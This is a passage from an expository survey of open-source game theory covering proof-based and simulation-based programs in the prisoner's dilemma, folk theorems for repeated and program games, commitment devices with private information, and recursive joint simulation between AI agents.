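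The reason is a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Suppose a proof system can prove, for some statement C, that "if there is a proof of C, then C is true". According to the theorem, the system can then prove C itself. A consistent system can therefore prove the premise only for statements it can also prove outright, which is surprising because the premise looks trivial enough to be provable for every statement.

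Let C be the statement "both DupocBots cooperate". If C has a proof, each program can find a proof that the other cooperates, and so each cooperates. Their code therefore ensures that if C is provable, C is true, which is the premise of Löb's theorem. The theorem then implies that C is provable, and if *k* is large enough, both programs find the proofs they need and cooperate.

Critch and colleagues outline why the theorem holds in this case. With the length limit left aside, the argument runs as follows:

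1. Logicians know how to construct sentences that refer to themselves. Let Z be the sentence "If Z has a proof, then both programs cooperate."
2. Suppose Z has a proof. A computer can check that proof, so the system can also prove that Z has one. Combining this fact with Z gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
3. The programs cooperate if there is such a proof. It follows that if Z has a proof, both programs cooperate. But this is what Z asserts, so steps 2 and 3 together have proved Z.
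4. Z therefore has a proof, and by Z itself, both programs cooperate.

The argument relies only on the fact that both programs act on a proof if there is one. It avoids the endless chain because it doesn't trace one program's reasoning about the other.

Whether the programs cooperate or defect depends on which statement they try to prove. CupodBot, the mirror image of DupocBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program defects. By the same argument, two CupodBots with a large enough *k* defect against each other, even though each cooperates by default. Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in a proof system it specifies, DupocBot defects and receives 3, while CupodBot cooperates and receives −1.

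Another program makes cooperation easier to prove by using a weaker condition. It cooperates if it can prove that *if it cooperates, the other program does too*. When it meets a copy of itself, the two halves of that statement are equivalent, so the proof is immediate. An opponent still can't exploit it, because the program cooperates only when the statement is true.

Proof search tolerates differences in spacing, comments and programming language. Barasz and colleagues show that two proof-searching programs can even use different proof systems, provided the systems share enough basic logic. But DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof, within its length limit, that the other program will cooperate. If a program would cooperate but its code is too complex to analyse, DupocBot defects and gets 3, while the other player gets −1. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper,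 Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) consider this a serious practical difficulty, since it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network.

Searching for a proof can also take very long, because the number of strings to check grows exponentially with the proof's length. A program that tries them in alphabetical order is impractically slow. Critch and colleagues reply that the order doesn't affect the result. If both programs tried the right proof first, they would finish in a fraction of a second. The programmers would then have to do some of the work themselves, by anticipating which proofs will be useful.

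### Running the other program

A program can also run the other program, with its own text as input, and copy the resulting action. This works if only one player does it. If Row publishes a binding program of this kind before Column submits anything, Column gets 2 by submitting a program that cooperates and 0 by submitting one that defects. But if both players submit such a program, neither program ever halts.

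Oesterheld's solution, in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), is a program that cooperates straight away with some small probability ε and otherwise runs the other program and copies its action. When two copies meet, one of the nested runs eventually cooperates without running its opponent, and each run above it copies that action. With ε = 0.1, this takes ten runs on average. The program closely resembles tit for tat in a repeated game, and Oesterheld builds a general method on this resemblance.

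A defector can exploit the small probability ε of blind cooperation. A program that always defects gets 3 with probability ε and 0 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 3ε. This is no better than the 2 from mutual cooperation as long as ε is at most 2/3. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives the same limit for a game with the same payoff differences. At ε = 0.1, the expected payoff from defecting is only 0.3.

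A player that simulates its opponent responds the same way to any two programs that behave the same, even if their code differs. Simulation also works on programs that nobody can interpret, because running a neural network doesn't require understanding it. However, the player needs a working copy of the opponent's program and enough computing time to run it.

The next table shows the payoff each of the three programs earns against four opponents, assuming that DupocBot's length limit is large enough.

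| Program | Exact copy | Copy with an added comment | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DupocBot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Simulation with ε = 0.1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −0.1 |

DupocBot and the simulating program both cooperate with an opponent that always cooperates, though they could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to defect in this case. Before cooperating, PrudentBot also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects, and an unconditional cooperator fails this test.

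Players don't have to agree on which of the two methods to use. Oesterheld proves that DupocBot and the simulating program cooperate with each other. Löb's theorem applies because the simulating program cooperates whenever DupocBot does. CliqueBot doesn't cooperate with either of them.

### What the mechanism assumes

All three programs depend on conditions that the rules of the program game simply impose:

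- **The program on display is the program that acts.** If Row could show Column's program a copy of CliqueBot while running a program that defects, Column's CliqueBot would cooperate and Row would get 3. Proof search and simulation would fail in the same way, because they would be examining the wrong program. Inspection that is merely incomplete or noisy raises further problems.
- **Nobody can change a program after the other has read it.** A player must also have no way to overrule the action it produces.
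- **Both programs halt.**

Theorists deal with programs that might never halt in several ways. Tennenholtz bans loops and gives a player who submits an invalid program a payoff worse than any in the game. Oesterheld allows a default action, such as defection, for any program that never finishes. Duclaux and colleagues admit only programs that halt against every other program in the set. DupocBot meets this condition because its length limit leaves it a finite number of strings to check.

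### Visibility and commitment

The divorcing couple shows why code inspection needs both of its ingredients, visibility of the other side's program and commitment to one's own.

Suppose first that the lawyers can see each other's type, but that either spouse can dismiss their lawyer at the last moment and act alone. If both hire flexible lawyers, each spouse can get 3 instead of 2 by dismissing theirs and being aggressive. Both therefore do so, and both end up with 0.

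Now suppose that neither spouse can dismiss a lawyer, but the lawyers can't tell each other's type. A flexible lawyer then can't treat flexible and tough opponents differently. If he cooperates with everyone, the other spouse can hire a tough lawyer and get 3. If he is aggressive towards everyone, he is no different from a tough lawyer. Whatever the husband's lawyer does, the wife gains 1 by having hers be aggressive, just as she would playing the original game herself. So both spouses again get 0, even though both commitments are binding.

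Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this second case. If programs receive no information about each other, choosing a program amounts to choosing an action, and equilibria in which players don't randomise produce only the outcomes they produce in the original game. The same holds if programs receive some information but each player can change their own program's action in any way without affecting what the other program observes. They call these changes undetectable deviations. Seeing part of a program therefore helps only if that part gives information about how the program will act.

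Kalai and colleagues cite differing arguments about hidden commitments in other games. Katz and Shapiro argued in 1985 that delegating to an agent whom the other side can't observe does not really change a game's equilibrium. Fershtman and Kalai argued in 1993 that it can make a large difference under a stricter definition of equilibrium. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a hidden instruction to cooperate always lowers the player's payoff by 1 and can't influence what the other side does.

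Human institutions may come closer than individuals to having both ingredients. Critch and colleagues imagine two institutions that inspect each other's rules, culture and staff, and find that each would cooperate if it knew the other was going to. The institutions then sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. The statement is not a contract and carries no penalty. Its argument is circular in the same way as DupocBot's, and Critch and colleagues suggest it could be valid for the same reason. But an institution can replace its staff or rewrite its rules after the inspection, so how reliable the prediction is depends on what prevents such changes.

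## The two folk theorems compared

Grim trigger and CliqueBot both sustain mutual cooperation, but players who can respond to each other's conduct can sustain many other outcomes too. Repetition and mutual transparency each have a folk theorem that identifies the payoffs players can reach in equilibrium. The two theorems cover nearly the same payoffs and have nearly the same proof, but they require different things of the players.

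### What each theorem states

The standard reference for repeated games is Fudenberg and Maskin's *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (1986). They measure payoffs as averages per round, the discounted total multiplied by 1 − δ, so a player who gets 2 in every round has an average of 2. For any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than their minmax value, the infinitely repeated game has a Nash equilibrium with exactly those average payoffs, provided the players discount the future little enough.

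The theorem for program games comes from Tennenholtz. As Cooper and colleagues state it, players can achieve a set of payoffs in a program equilibrium if and only if the payoffs are feasible "without correlation" and individually rational. This includes payoffs exactly equal to the minmax value.

The phrase "without correlation" marks a difference in what counts as feasible. Fudenberg and Maskin let the players base their actions on a public random draw, such as a coin toss that everyone sees, so every weighted average of the payoffs in the game's table is feasible. Tennenholtz's programs each randomise separately. In the running example this makes no difference. Cooperating always costs a player 1 and gives the other 3, so expected payoffs depend on how often each player cooperates and not on whether they do so at the same time. Both theorems therefore apply to the region with corners (0,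 0), (8/3, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 8/3), except that the repeated-game theorem leaves out the two edges along which one player gets 0. (Mutual defection, at the corner where those edges meet, is an equilibrium anyway.)

### One proof in two settings

The players reach the unequal payoffs (2.5, 0.5) if Column always cooperates and Row cooperates half the time. The table shows how each theorem's proof makes this arrangement an equilibrium.

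| | Repeated game | Program game |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreed play** | Column always cooperates; Row cooperates when a public coin lands heads | Column's program cooperates; Row's program cooperates with probability 1/2 |
| **Detecting a deviation** | Each player compares the other's last move with the agreed one | Each program compares the other's text with its own |
| **Punishment** | Defect in every later round | Defect in this play |
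| **Deviator's payoff** | At most 3 once, then at most 0 per round | At most 0 |

In other games, the punishment is whatever action holds the deviator to their minmax value. In the running example, neither the repeated game nor the game with mutual transparency has an equilibrium that gives a player less than 0, because players can guarantee themselves 0 by always defecting.

The two programs have to be identical to pass the test, but Row's must behave differently from Column's. Tennenholtz solves this by giving each program an index that identifies the player it acts for. The shared text can then have the program cooperate with probability 1/2 when acting for Row and with probability 1 when acting for Column. With more players, the text contains a table of constants that lists each player's part in the agreed play and, for every possible deviator, each other player's part in the punishment.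 The program checks the other players' texts one after another and punishes the first player whose text differs.

Row's coin toss shows that the two mechanisms let Column check different things. In the repeated game, Column sees Row's moves but not the probabilities behind them. If Row tossed the coin in private, Row could defect in every round and blame bad luck. A public coin lets Column tell a permitted defection from a forbidden one, as would a fixed schedule of alternating cooperation and defection. In the program game, Row's program text contains the probability, so Column's program can check it before Row's program makes a random draw.

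### Patience

In the running example, a player who defects when the agreement says to cooperate gains 1. If that player expected an average of *v* from each later round, the punishment costs δ*v* / (1 − δ). The player keeps to the agreement if this is at least 1, which gives

δ ≥ 1 / (1 + *v*)

For mutual cooperation, *v* is 2 and the threshold is 1/3. At (2.5, 0.5), Column expects only 0.5 per round, so the threshold rises to 2/3. A player who expects 0.1 needs a δ of at least 0.91. A player who gets less from an agreement has less to lose by breaking it, and so has to be more patient to keep it.

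At (8/3, 0), where Row cooperates one time in three, Column's expected payoff from later rounds is 0. If the players draw Row's action afresh each round, Column does better by defecting at any δ below 1, because punishment would also leave Column with 0. This is why the theorem requires payoffs strictly above the minmax value. Fudenberg and Maskin cite an example by Forges, Mertens and Neyman showing that the requirement matters.

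In the program game, as with CliqueBot, a deviator never collects the gain of 1, so the only condition is that *v* is at least 0. At (8/3, 0), Column would neither gain nor lose by leaving the agreement. The theorem holds exactly, however impatient the players are. As Tennenholtz notes, though, a real computer using *k* binary digits can store a probability only to within 2^−*k*, so the programmers would have to round Row's 1/3 slightly.

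### Taking turns when there is only one turn

One advantage of repetition does not show up in the running example, because players can already reach every feasible payoff by randomising separately. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this advantage with another game, which they call fight-or-relinquish.

| | Column fights | Column relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Row fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Row relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

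Fighting is strictly dominant, and each player's minmax value is 2. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, no single cell gives both players more than 2. For both to do better, one has to fight while the other relinquishes, and they have to share the two roles. An even split would give each player 5 on average.

In a repeated game they can take turns. Suppose it is Row's turn to relinquish, and a refusal leads both to fight forever. Relinquishing gives Row 0 now, 10 in the next round, 0 in the one after that, and so on, for a total of 10δ / (1 − δ²). Refusing gives 2 in every round, for a total of 2 / (1 − δ). Relinquishing is at least as good when

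10δ ≥ 2(1 + δ)

which means δ ≥ 1/4. The player who fights first has an advantage, with an average of 10 / (1 + δ) against 10δ / (1 + δ) for the other. At δ = 1/4 the averages are 8 and 2, and at δ = 0.9 they are about 5.3 and 4.7. They approach 5 each only as δ approaches 1. Tossing a public coin before every round would give each player an expected 5 from the start, but it raises the threshold to 2/5, because a player who relinquishes now can no longer count on fighting in the next round.

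In a single play, nobody gets a second turn. If the two programs randomise separately and each fights with probability *f*, a player's expected payoff is

2*f*² + 10*f*(1 − *f*) = 10*f* − 8*f*²

This is highest at *f* = 5/8, where it equals 3 1/8. The players can't reach 5 because the draws are separate, so both programs fight 39% of the time and both relinquish 14% of the time.

Row and Column need a single random draw that settles both their actions, without a third party and without either player being able to rig it. Game theorists call this a jointly controlled lottery. In the version used by Kalai and colleagues, each player picks a random number between 0 and 1 and submits it as part of a commitment device. The devices add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. If the result is below 1/2, Row fights and Column relinquishes. Otherwise, Column fights and Row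 relinquishes. For example, if Row picks 0.7 and Column picks 0.6, the sum is 1.3, the result is 0.3, and Row fights.

Column can't bias this lottery as long as Row picks every number with equal probability. If the numbers from 0 to 1 are arranged in a circle, Column's number shifts Row's some distance around it, and the result is still equally likely to be anywhere on the circle. The same holds with the roles swapped.

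Each device in their proof contains a description of the agreed lottery, the player's random number, and a fallback action. If the two descriptions match, the devices add the numbers and carry out the result. If the descriptions differ, each device plays its fallback action, which in this game is to fight. A player who submits a different description therefore gets at most 2 instead of an expected 5. A player who picks the number in some other way does not change the lottery's odds. In any finite two-player game, the same construction produces any weighted average of the cells that gives both players at least the minmax value. A finite supply of devices is enough if the players round the probabilities to multiples of 1/*n*.

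The lottery works only because the players have committed to its result. If a coin toss produced only a recommendation, Row would fight when told to relinquish and get 2 instead of 0. Kalai and colleagues point out that, in this game, such recommendations can support only the payoffs (2, 2).

They also describe a version that uses paper contracts. Two people each want one indivisible thing, such as custody of a child, and get nothing if both insist or both yield. If only one insists, that person gets 3 and the other gets 2. Each signs a contract and encloses the number 1 or 2 in a sealed envelope. Under the contracts, the first person insists and the second yields if the numbers match, and they swap roles if the numbers differ. Someone who picks either number with equal probability expects 2.5 whatever the other person encloses. Instead of using an envelope, each person could openly submit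 a large number that is the product of either two or three primes. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can tell which, but the person who built the number can later prove it by revealing the factors.

### Draws that the other program can read

Tennenholtz's theorem doesn't reach (5, 5) because neither program can take account of the other's random draw. Each player submits one definite program, which outputs a probability, and the draw comes after the programs have read each other. Kalai and colleagues have the players randomise first and submit devices that contain the results, so each device can read both numbers.

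Early draws also cause a problem when the punishment must be unpredictable. In a second game in Kalai and colleagues' paper, a trendsetter and a copier can each fight in style A or style B. If both fight, the copier gets 3 and the trendsetter 1 when the styles match, and the reverse when they differ. As before, a player who fights alone gets 10 and the other gets 0. To hold the copier to an average of 2, the trendsetter has to choose between the styles at random. But if the trendsetter writes the chosen style into the device in advance, a copier whose device can read it will match the style and get 3.

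Players therefore need random draws that the other side can read for the agreed play, and hidden draws for the punishment. Tennenholtz's programs draw too late for the other program to read the result, so in a symmetric equilibrium of the second game they can give each player at most 3 1/8, although (5, 5) is feasible. Kalai and colleagues get both kinds of draw by restricting the set of devices so that none can respond to the other's fallback action. A fallback drawn in advance then still works as a hidden draw. A program that carried a random number in its text and could also draw privately at the last moment would have both kinds too.

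### Whether anyone would carry out the punishment

The repeated-game theorem stated above guarantees only a Nash equilibrium. It shows that no player gains by deviating if the others would punish, but not that they would. In the running example they would, since defecting forever is a best reply to an opponent who does the same. The question is harder when punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff.

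Suppose the running example had a third action, attacking, which lowers the attacker's payoff by 1 and the other player's by 2. The minmax value would then be −2, which is what a player gets by defecting while the other attacks. Column could threaten to attack Row forever if Row defects. But once Row has defected, each attack would lower Column's own payoff by 1, so Column would rather defect too.

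One way to make such a threat credible is to threaten the punisher as well. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and separately Ariel Rubinstein, worked this out for players who do not discount the future. Anyone who fails to punish is punished, anyone who fails to carry out that punishment is punished in turn, and so on. Fudenberg and Maskin show that discounting can make this scheme fail. In one of their examples, punishing hurts the punisher more than the target, so each punishment has to last longer than the one it enforces. Players who discount care little about the distant end of a long punishment, so eventually making it longer cannot make it severe enough.

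For two players, Fudenberg and Maskin found a simpler scheme. After any deviation, both players punish each other for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the agreed play. If either fails to punish, the count starts again. In the game with attacks, one round is enough. Suppose δ = 0.5 and Row has just defected. If both now attack, each gets −3 and then 2 in every later round, for a discounted total of −3 + 2 = −1. If Column defects instead of attacking, Column gets −2 in this round but faces the same punishment in the next, for a total of −2 + 0.5 × (−1) = −2.5. So Column attacks. Row does better not to defect at all, because defecting gives 3 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2.5, while steady cooperation gives 4. In this game, the scheme works at any δ of at least 1/5, while grim trigger works only at 1/3 or above. Fudenberg and Maskin use the scheme to prove that in any two-player game, sufficiently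 patient players can reach every feasible payoff above the minmax value in a subgame perfect equilibrium.

Random punishments are harder to enforce in a repeated game, because the other players see only the action a punisher took, not the probabilities behind it. Fudenberg and Maskin deal with this by adjusting later payoffs according to the action taken, so that the punisher is indifferent among the actions the punishment calls for.

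If Column's program is written to attack when the two programs' texts differ, it will attack automatically when Row deviates. Column would then prefer to call off the attack but has no move left. Including the threat doesn't lower Column's payoff as long as Row keeps to the agreement. Subgame perfection adds no further requirement, because players in the program game choose simultaneously and have no later stage at which to reconsider.

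The drawback is that programs also carry out threats that everybody regrets. If both players agree on such a program and Row's copy contains a stray space, the programs attack each other and each player gets −3. With CliqueBot, each player would have lost only the 2 from cooperating.

### Three or more players

With three players, a credible punishment may not exist. In an example from Fudenberg and Maskin, three players each choose between two actions. Each gets 1 if all three choose the same action and 0 otherwise. Any two can hold the third to 0 by choosing different actions, so the minmax value is 0. Yet no subgame perfect equilibrium of the repeated game gives the players an average payoff below 1/4, however patient they are.

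The proof uses the fact that each player chooses one of the two actions with probability at least 1/2. With three players, at least two must favour the same action. The remaining player can join them and get at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 in that round. Let *a* be the lowest average payoff in any subgame perfect equilibrium. This player's average payoff is then at least (1 − δ)/4 + δ*a*. In equilibrium, no player can gain by deviating, so *a* must be at least this large, which simplifies to *a* ≥ 1/4. Since all three players always receive the same payoff, the other two can't make the deviator worse off without hurting themselves equally.

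Programs can hold everyone to 0 in the same game. Suppose the players agree on a program text that makes the first two choose left and the third choose right. If one player's text differs, the other two players' programs choose differently from each other. Nobody can gain by submitting another program, so the players are stuck with the worst possible outcome even though their interests coincide perfectly. The payoffs that code inspection adds here are between 0 and 1/4, and the players would rather avoid all of them.

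Fudenberg and Maskin's example is an extreme case. They prove that the theorem holds for three or more players if the players' payoffs can vary independently enough for the group to reward the punishers afterwards. Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, found that a weaker condition is enough. No two players can have equivalent payoffs, meaning that no player's payoffs are just a rescaled version of another's. In their proof, each player has a personal agreement to which the group moves after punishing that player. Every player does worse under their own agreement than under anyone else's. A punisher who shirks is punished next, and the group then moves to that punisher's own agreement. If two players had equivalent payoffs, no agreement could be worse for one without being worse for the other. Abreu and colleagues also show that their condition is necessary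 in a wide class of games.

When players see each other's actions imperfectly, cooperation through repetition also depends on the number of players. In *Repeated Games with Many Players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021) let three quantities vary together: the number of players *N*, the discount factor δ, and the amount of information *K* that public signals carry about the players' actions. If (1 − δ)*N*/*K* grows without limit, the players can do no better than if they hardly cared about the future. If (1 − δ)*N* log(*N*)/*K* shrinks to zero, a folk theorem holds, and the players can sustain cooperation by auditing everyone at random with the same probability in every round. So 1 − δ must roughly halve to keep cooperation possible when the number of players doubles and the amount of information stays fixed. Tennenholtz's theorem has no such condition, but it assumes that every program reads the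 full text of every other.

Larger groups can also punish more harshly if they coordinate. Suppose Ann and Bob each pick heads or tails while Cara calls one side. Cara gets 0 if both of them picked the side she called, and otherwise 1. If Ann and Bob each toss their own coin, Cara's expected payoff is 3/4, the lowest they can force by randomising separately. If they share one coin toss that Cara can't see, it falls to 1/2. Fudenberg and Maskin exclude such hidden coordination, as most work on repeated games does. Kalai and colleagues allow it and suggest that the punishers arrange it with a jointly controlled lottery.

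Results for larger groups can depend heavily on what happens when conditional strategies conflict. In *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, Bastianello and Ismail (2021) let players condition directly on each other's actions, the kind of rule that led to circularity in Nigel Howard's work. Unless exactly one outcome is consistent with every player's rule, all players get 0, which is no higher than any payoff in the game. With two players, this gives a folk theorem much like the others. With four or more, any combination of actions can be an equilibrium, even if it leaves some players below their minmax value, because a player who deviates alone can't bring about a different consistent outcome and so gets 0.

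### Private information

So far, all players have known each other's payoffs. When players know things that others don't, they can use devices that read each other to share information as well as to make threats. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a treasure buried with equal probability in one of three places. One player lives at the first place, the other at the second, and each knows whether the treasure is at their own place. It takes two people to dig, they can't talk, and they must choose where to go at the same time. Without the devices, they can meet at the treasure at most two times out of three.

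With commitment devices, the players always find the treasure. A "stubborn" device sends its owner home. A "flexible" device sends its owner to the other player's home if the other device is stubborn, and to the third place otherwise. Each player submits the stubborn device if the treasure is at their own home and the flexible one if it isn't. The choice of device therefore conveys whether the treasure is at that player's home, and the other device can respond to it within the same play.

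Players whose interests conflict may have reason to mislead each other. Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, considers players who choose their devices after learning their own private information but not the others'. The equilibrium payoffs are those that are feasible, individually rational given what each player knows at that point, and incentive compatible. Incentive compatibility means that no player could gain by acting as if their private information were different.

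Incentive compatibility can rule out good outcomes. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, describe two countries on the brink of war over a territory. Country 1 offers a division, and if Country 2 rejects it, they fight. Suppose Country 2 would win with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, the winner's prize is 1, and fighting costs each side 0.1. A strong Country 2 accepts an offer of 0.6 or more, and a weak one accepts 0.2. Country 1 doesn't know which it faces. If it thinks the chance of a strong army is below 2/3, it does best to offer 0.2 and risk a war.

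A strong Country 2 could prevent the war by letting inspectors in. But the inspectors would discover a weak point in its defences, which Country 1 would then attack, so Country 2 keeps them out. Paying Country 2 what its army is worth isn't incentive compatible, because a weak Country 2 would claim to be strong.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is a device that reveals verified information only if certain conditions are met. Country 2's device opens the country to inspection only if Country 1's device is committed to offering 0.7 to a strong opponent and 0.3 to a weak one, and to not exploiting the weak point. If Country 2 is strong, it gets 0.7 instead of the 0.6 it could expect from war, and Country 1 gets 0.3 instead of 0.2. DiGiovanni and Clifton use such devices to prove a folk theorem without the incentive compatibility condition, but this requires the stronger assumption that the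 devices can prove what they reveal.

Repetition does less well with private information. Forges and Salomon (2014), in *Bayesian Repeated Games and Reputation*, study games in which players know their own payoffs but not the others', and in which the group can punish a player as harshly as possible without knowing that player's private information. If players don't discount the future, every equilibrium payoff of the repeated game is also in the set that Forges found for commitment devices, but the repeated game may reach only part of that set. In some games about paying for a public good, it has no equilibrium. Equilibria do exist when players discount, but Forges and Salomon had to construct them separately because the simple description of the undiscounted case no longer applies.

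### Computing the punishment

Both proofs assume that the players know how to hold a deviator to the minmax value. This punishment is easy to compute with two players, but with three or more it can be practically impossible to compute in large games. *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) shows this by encoding a known hard problem as the problem of finding the punishment.

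The problem is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points share a colour. In the game version, two players each name a point and a colour, and a third tries to guess a point that one of them named. The third player wins by guessing correctly, or if the first two give one point two colours or give connected points the same colour. If the network has *n* points, the first two can hold the third to a winning chance of 1/*n* by following a valid colouring, but they can't do so if none exists. Anyone who could compute the minmax value accurately could therefore tell whether a network has a valid colouring. Computer scientists know no efficient method for doing this and expect to find none.

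Borgs and colleagues also prove that finding any equilibrium of a repeated game with three or more players is as hard as finding one in a one-shot game with one fewer player, which computer scientists likewise believe is intractable in general. This result applies only to repeated games. But the difficulty of computing punishments affects program games too, because Tennenholtz's program contains the punishments as constants that a player must compute before submitting it.

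This obstacle disappears if the punishers can coordinate. If the first two players can share a hidden random draw, they can always name the same point in the same colour. They then never contradict themselves, and they hold the third player to 1/*n* without needing to colour the network. In general, punishers who can coordinate in secret act like a single player, so the easy two-player calculation applies again.

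### Too many equilibria

Neither theorem predicts that players will cooperate. In Rasmusen's (1992) summary of the theorem for repeated games, such a game "has many different equilibrium outcomes", as do program games. Mutual defection is one of them in both cases. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that an equilibrium of the original game is also a program equilibrium if players don't randomise in it.

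Other equilibria are unequal: programs can sustain payoffs of (8/3, 0) just as they can sustain (2, 2), and patient players in a repeated game can get as close to (8/3, 0) as they like.

Stronger threats make matters worse because they lower the minmax value, which admits more outcomes. In the version of the game with attacks, suppose that under the agreed text Column's program attacks and Row's defects, but either program attacks if the other's text differs. Column gets −1 and Row gets −2. If Row submitted another program, it still couldn't get more than −2, and if Column did, it would drop from −1 to −2 or less. The programs are therefore in equilibrium, even though Column lowers its own payoff to hurt Row and both players would be better off if neither did anything.

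Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the problem and compare it to a visit to an estate agent's office. A buyer and a seller find a large, possibly infinite, stack of contracts, and a sale takes place only if both sign the same one. Every contract that leaves both better off is an equilibrium. Without talking, they are unlikely to pick the same contract, but Kalai and colleagues expect that even a non-binding conversation would usually let them settle on one.

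## Simulation that makes a single play equivalent to a repeated game

The two folk theorems are similar, and *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a procedure that turns one kind of game into the other. The players act for real only once, but they may first watch simulations of themselves playing the same game. If the simulated players can watch simulations too, the single play has the same equilibria as an infinitely repeated game.

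Simulation requires players that a computer can copy and run, so Kovarik and colleagues write about AI agents, a term they use broadly enough to include a short script. They assume that all players, including simulated ones, care only about the payoffs of the real play.

### Why one simulation is not enough

Suppose a device obtains the code of Row and Column, simulates a prisoner's dilemma between them, and shows the outcome on a screen before the real players choose their actions. Column could adopt the rule of cooperating only if Row cooperated in the simulation, which seems to give Row a reason to cooperate there.

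Column has no reason to follow this rule. Only real players see a simulation, so a player who sees one knows that it is a real player and that nobody will respond to what it does next. Defecting raises its payoff by 1 whatever the simulation shows, so both real players defect and get 0. Kovarik and colleagues compare this to playing the dilemma twice when only the second round counts.

### The recursive device

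The remedy is to give the simulated players the same device. To prevent an endless chain of simulations, the device sometimes refuses to run one, say 1% of the time. Kovarik and colleagues write the procedure as a short program, which works as follows:

1. With a fixed probability, the device refuses to simulate, and the screen stays empty.
2. Otherwise, it simulates the whole situation, starting again from step 1. When that simulation ends, the screen shows its outcome and the outcomes of any simulations inside it.
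3. Both players read the screen and choose their actions at the same time.
4. The device adds the two actions to the end of the record.

The real players act last, and only the last pair of actions in the record determines the payoffs.

Suppose the device runs only two nested simulations. The players in the inner simulation have no simulation to watch, so they act first. The players in the outer simulation wait for the inner one to finish, and the real players wait for the outer one. Under grim trigger, a player cooperates if the screen is empty or shows only cooperation by the other player, and otherwise defects. The table compares a run in which both players use grim trigger with one in which Row defects whenever the screen shows at least one outcome.

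| Who acts | Outcomes on the screen | Both use grim trigger | Row defects after seeing an outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players in the inner simulation | 0 | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| Players in the outer simulation | 1 | Both cooperate | Row defects, Column cooperates |
| Real players | 2 | Both cooperate | Both defect |
| **Real payoffs** | | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

In the second run, the real Column defects too, having seen Row defect. If the device had run only one simulation, the real Row would have defected first and collected 3.

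### Why the players cooperate

A player about to act can see how many simulations ran inside its own situation, but not whether that situation is itself a simulation whose outcome other players are waiting to see. If *p* is the probability that the device runs a simulation, the player is real with probability 1 − *p*, regardless of how many simulated outcomes it has seen.

Suppose Column uses grim trigger and Row has seen only cooperation. If Row always cooperates, the real Row gets 2. If Row defects now, there are two possibilities. With probability 1 − *p* this is reality, and Row gets 3. With probability *p* it is a simulation, in which case Column will defect from then on and the real Row will get at most 0. Cooperating is at least as good when

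2 ≥ 3(1 − *p*)

which means *p* ≥ 1/3, the same as the critical discount factor in the running example. At the threshold, the device runs an average of just half a simulation per play.

This calculation requires a player to assign a probability to being real, and philosophers disagree about how to do that when several situations look the same from the inside. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, for example, someone wakes once or twice, depending on a coin toss, without remembering any earlier awakening. The disagreement has little effect here because, although players waiting at different levels can't tell their situations apart, each level has a different number of outcomes on the screen by the time they act. Kovarik and colleagues show that two of the three main methods of assigning probabilities therefore give *p*ⁿ(1 − *p*) as the probability of being *n* levels below reality. The third gives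 a different answer, but it would also do so in an ordinary repeated game of uncertain length.

### The equivalence theorem

Kovarik and colleagues prove that for any game and any number of players, each combination of strategies has the same expected payoffs under recursive joint simulation as in the infinitely repeated game with discount factor *p*. Payoffs in the repeated game are averages per round, as in the folk theorem. Their two-step proof uses an intermediate repeated game of unknown length in which only the last round's payoffs count.

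In a repeated game that continues after each round with probability *p*, the players reach round *k* with probability *p*^(*k*−1). Multiplying payoffs by 1 − *p* to get averages gives round *k* a weight of *p*^(*k*−1)(1 − *p*), which is also the probability that round *k* is the last. Paying the players only for the last round therefore leaves their expected payoffs unchanged, provided they don't know which round it is.

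The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round, because its players act first and have no earlier outcomes to see. Each later pair sees everything the earlier pairs did, and the real players play the last round. The device decides how many simulations to run before anyone acts, whereas in a repeated game chance decides after each round whether to continue. This makes no difference to the players, because in either case they don't know when they act whether another round will follow.

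Only expected payoffs have to match. If both players always cooperate and *p* is 0.5, the device gives each player 2 every time. The corresponding repeated game, with payoffs scaled in the same way, gives each player a total of 1 if it ends after one round, 2 if it ends after two rounds and so on, for an average of 2.

The folk theorem for repeated games therefore carries over. If *p* is high enough, players in a single real play can reach any feasible payoffs above their minmax values. Some of these outcomes are unfair. Kovarik and colleagues mention an agreement under which one player must accept being exploited whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. In the running example with *p* = 0.99, this agreement would give the favoured player about 2.10 on average and the other about 1.69.

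In some games, the theorem also allows outcomes that are worse for everyone than playing without the device. Kovarik and colleagues expect this to matter little in practice, because players must choose to hand their decision to an agent the device can simulate, and would do so only if they expected to gain. This argument barely narrows the outcomes in the running example, because both players get 0 without the device and no equilibrium with it gives either of them less.

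The players' patience and their chance of meeting again determine δ, but whoever builds the device can choose *p*. Two strangers who will never meet again can set *p* to 0.99. A higher *p* takes more computing time, and at 0.99 the device runs 99 simulations on average.

### When the players know the maximum depth

No real computer can run unlimited simulations. If the device runs each further simulation with probability 0.8 but never runs more than three, the real players see no outcomes with probability 0.2, one with probability 0.16, two with probability 0.128 and three with probability 0.512.

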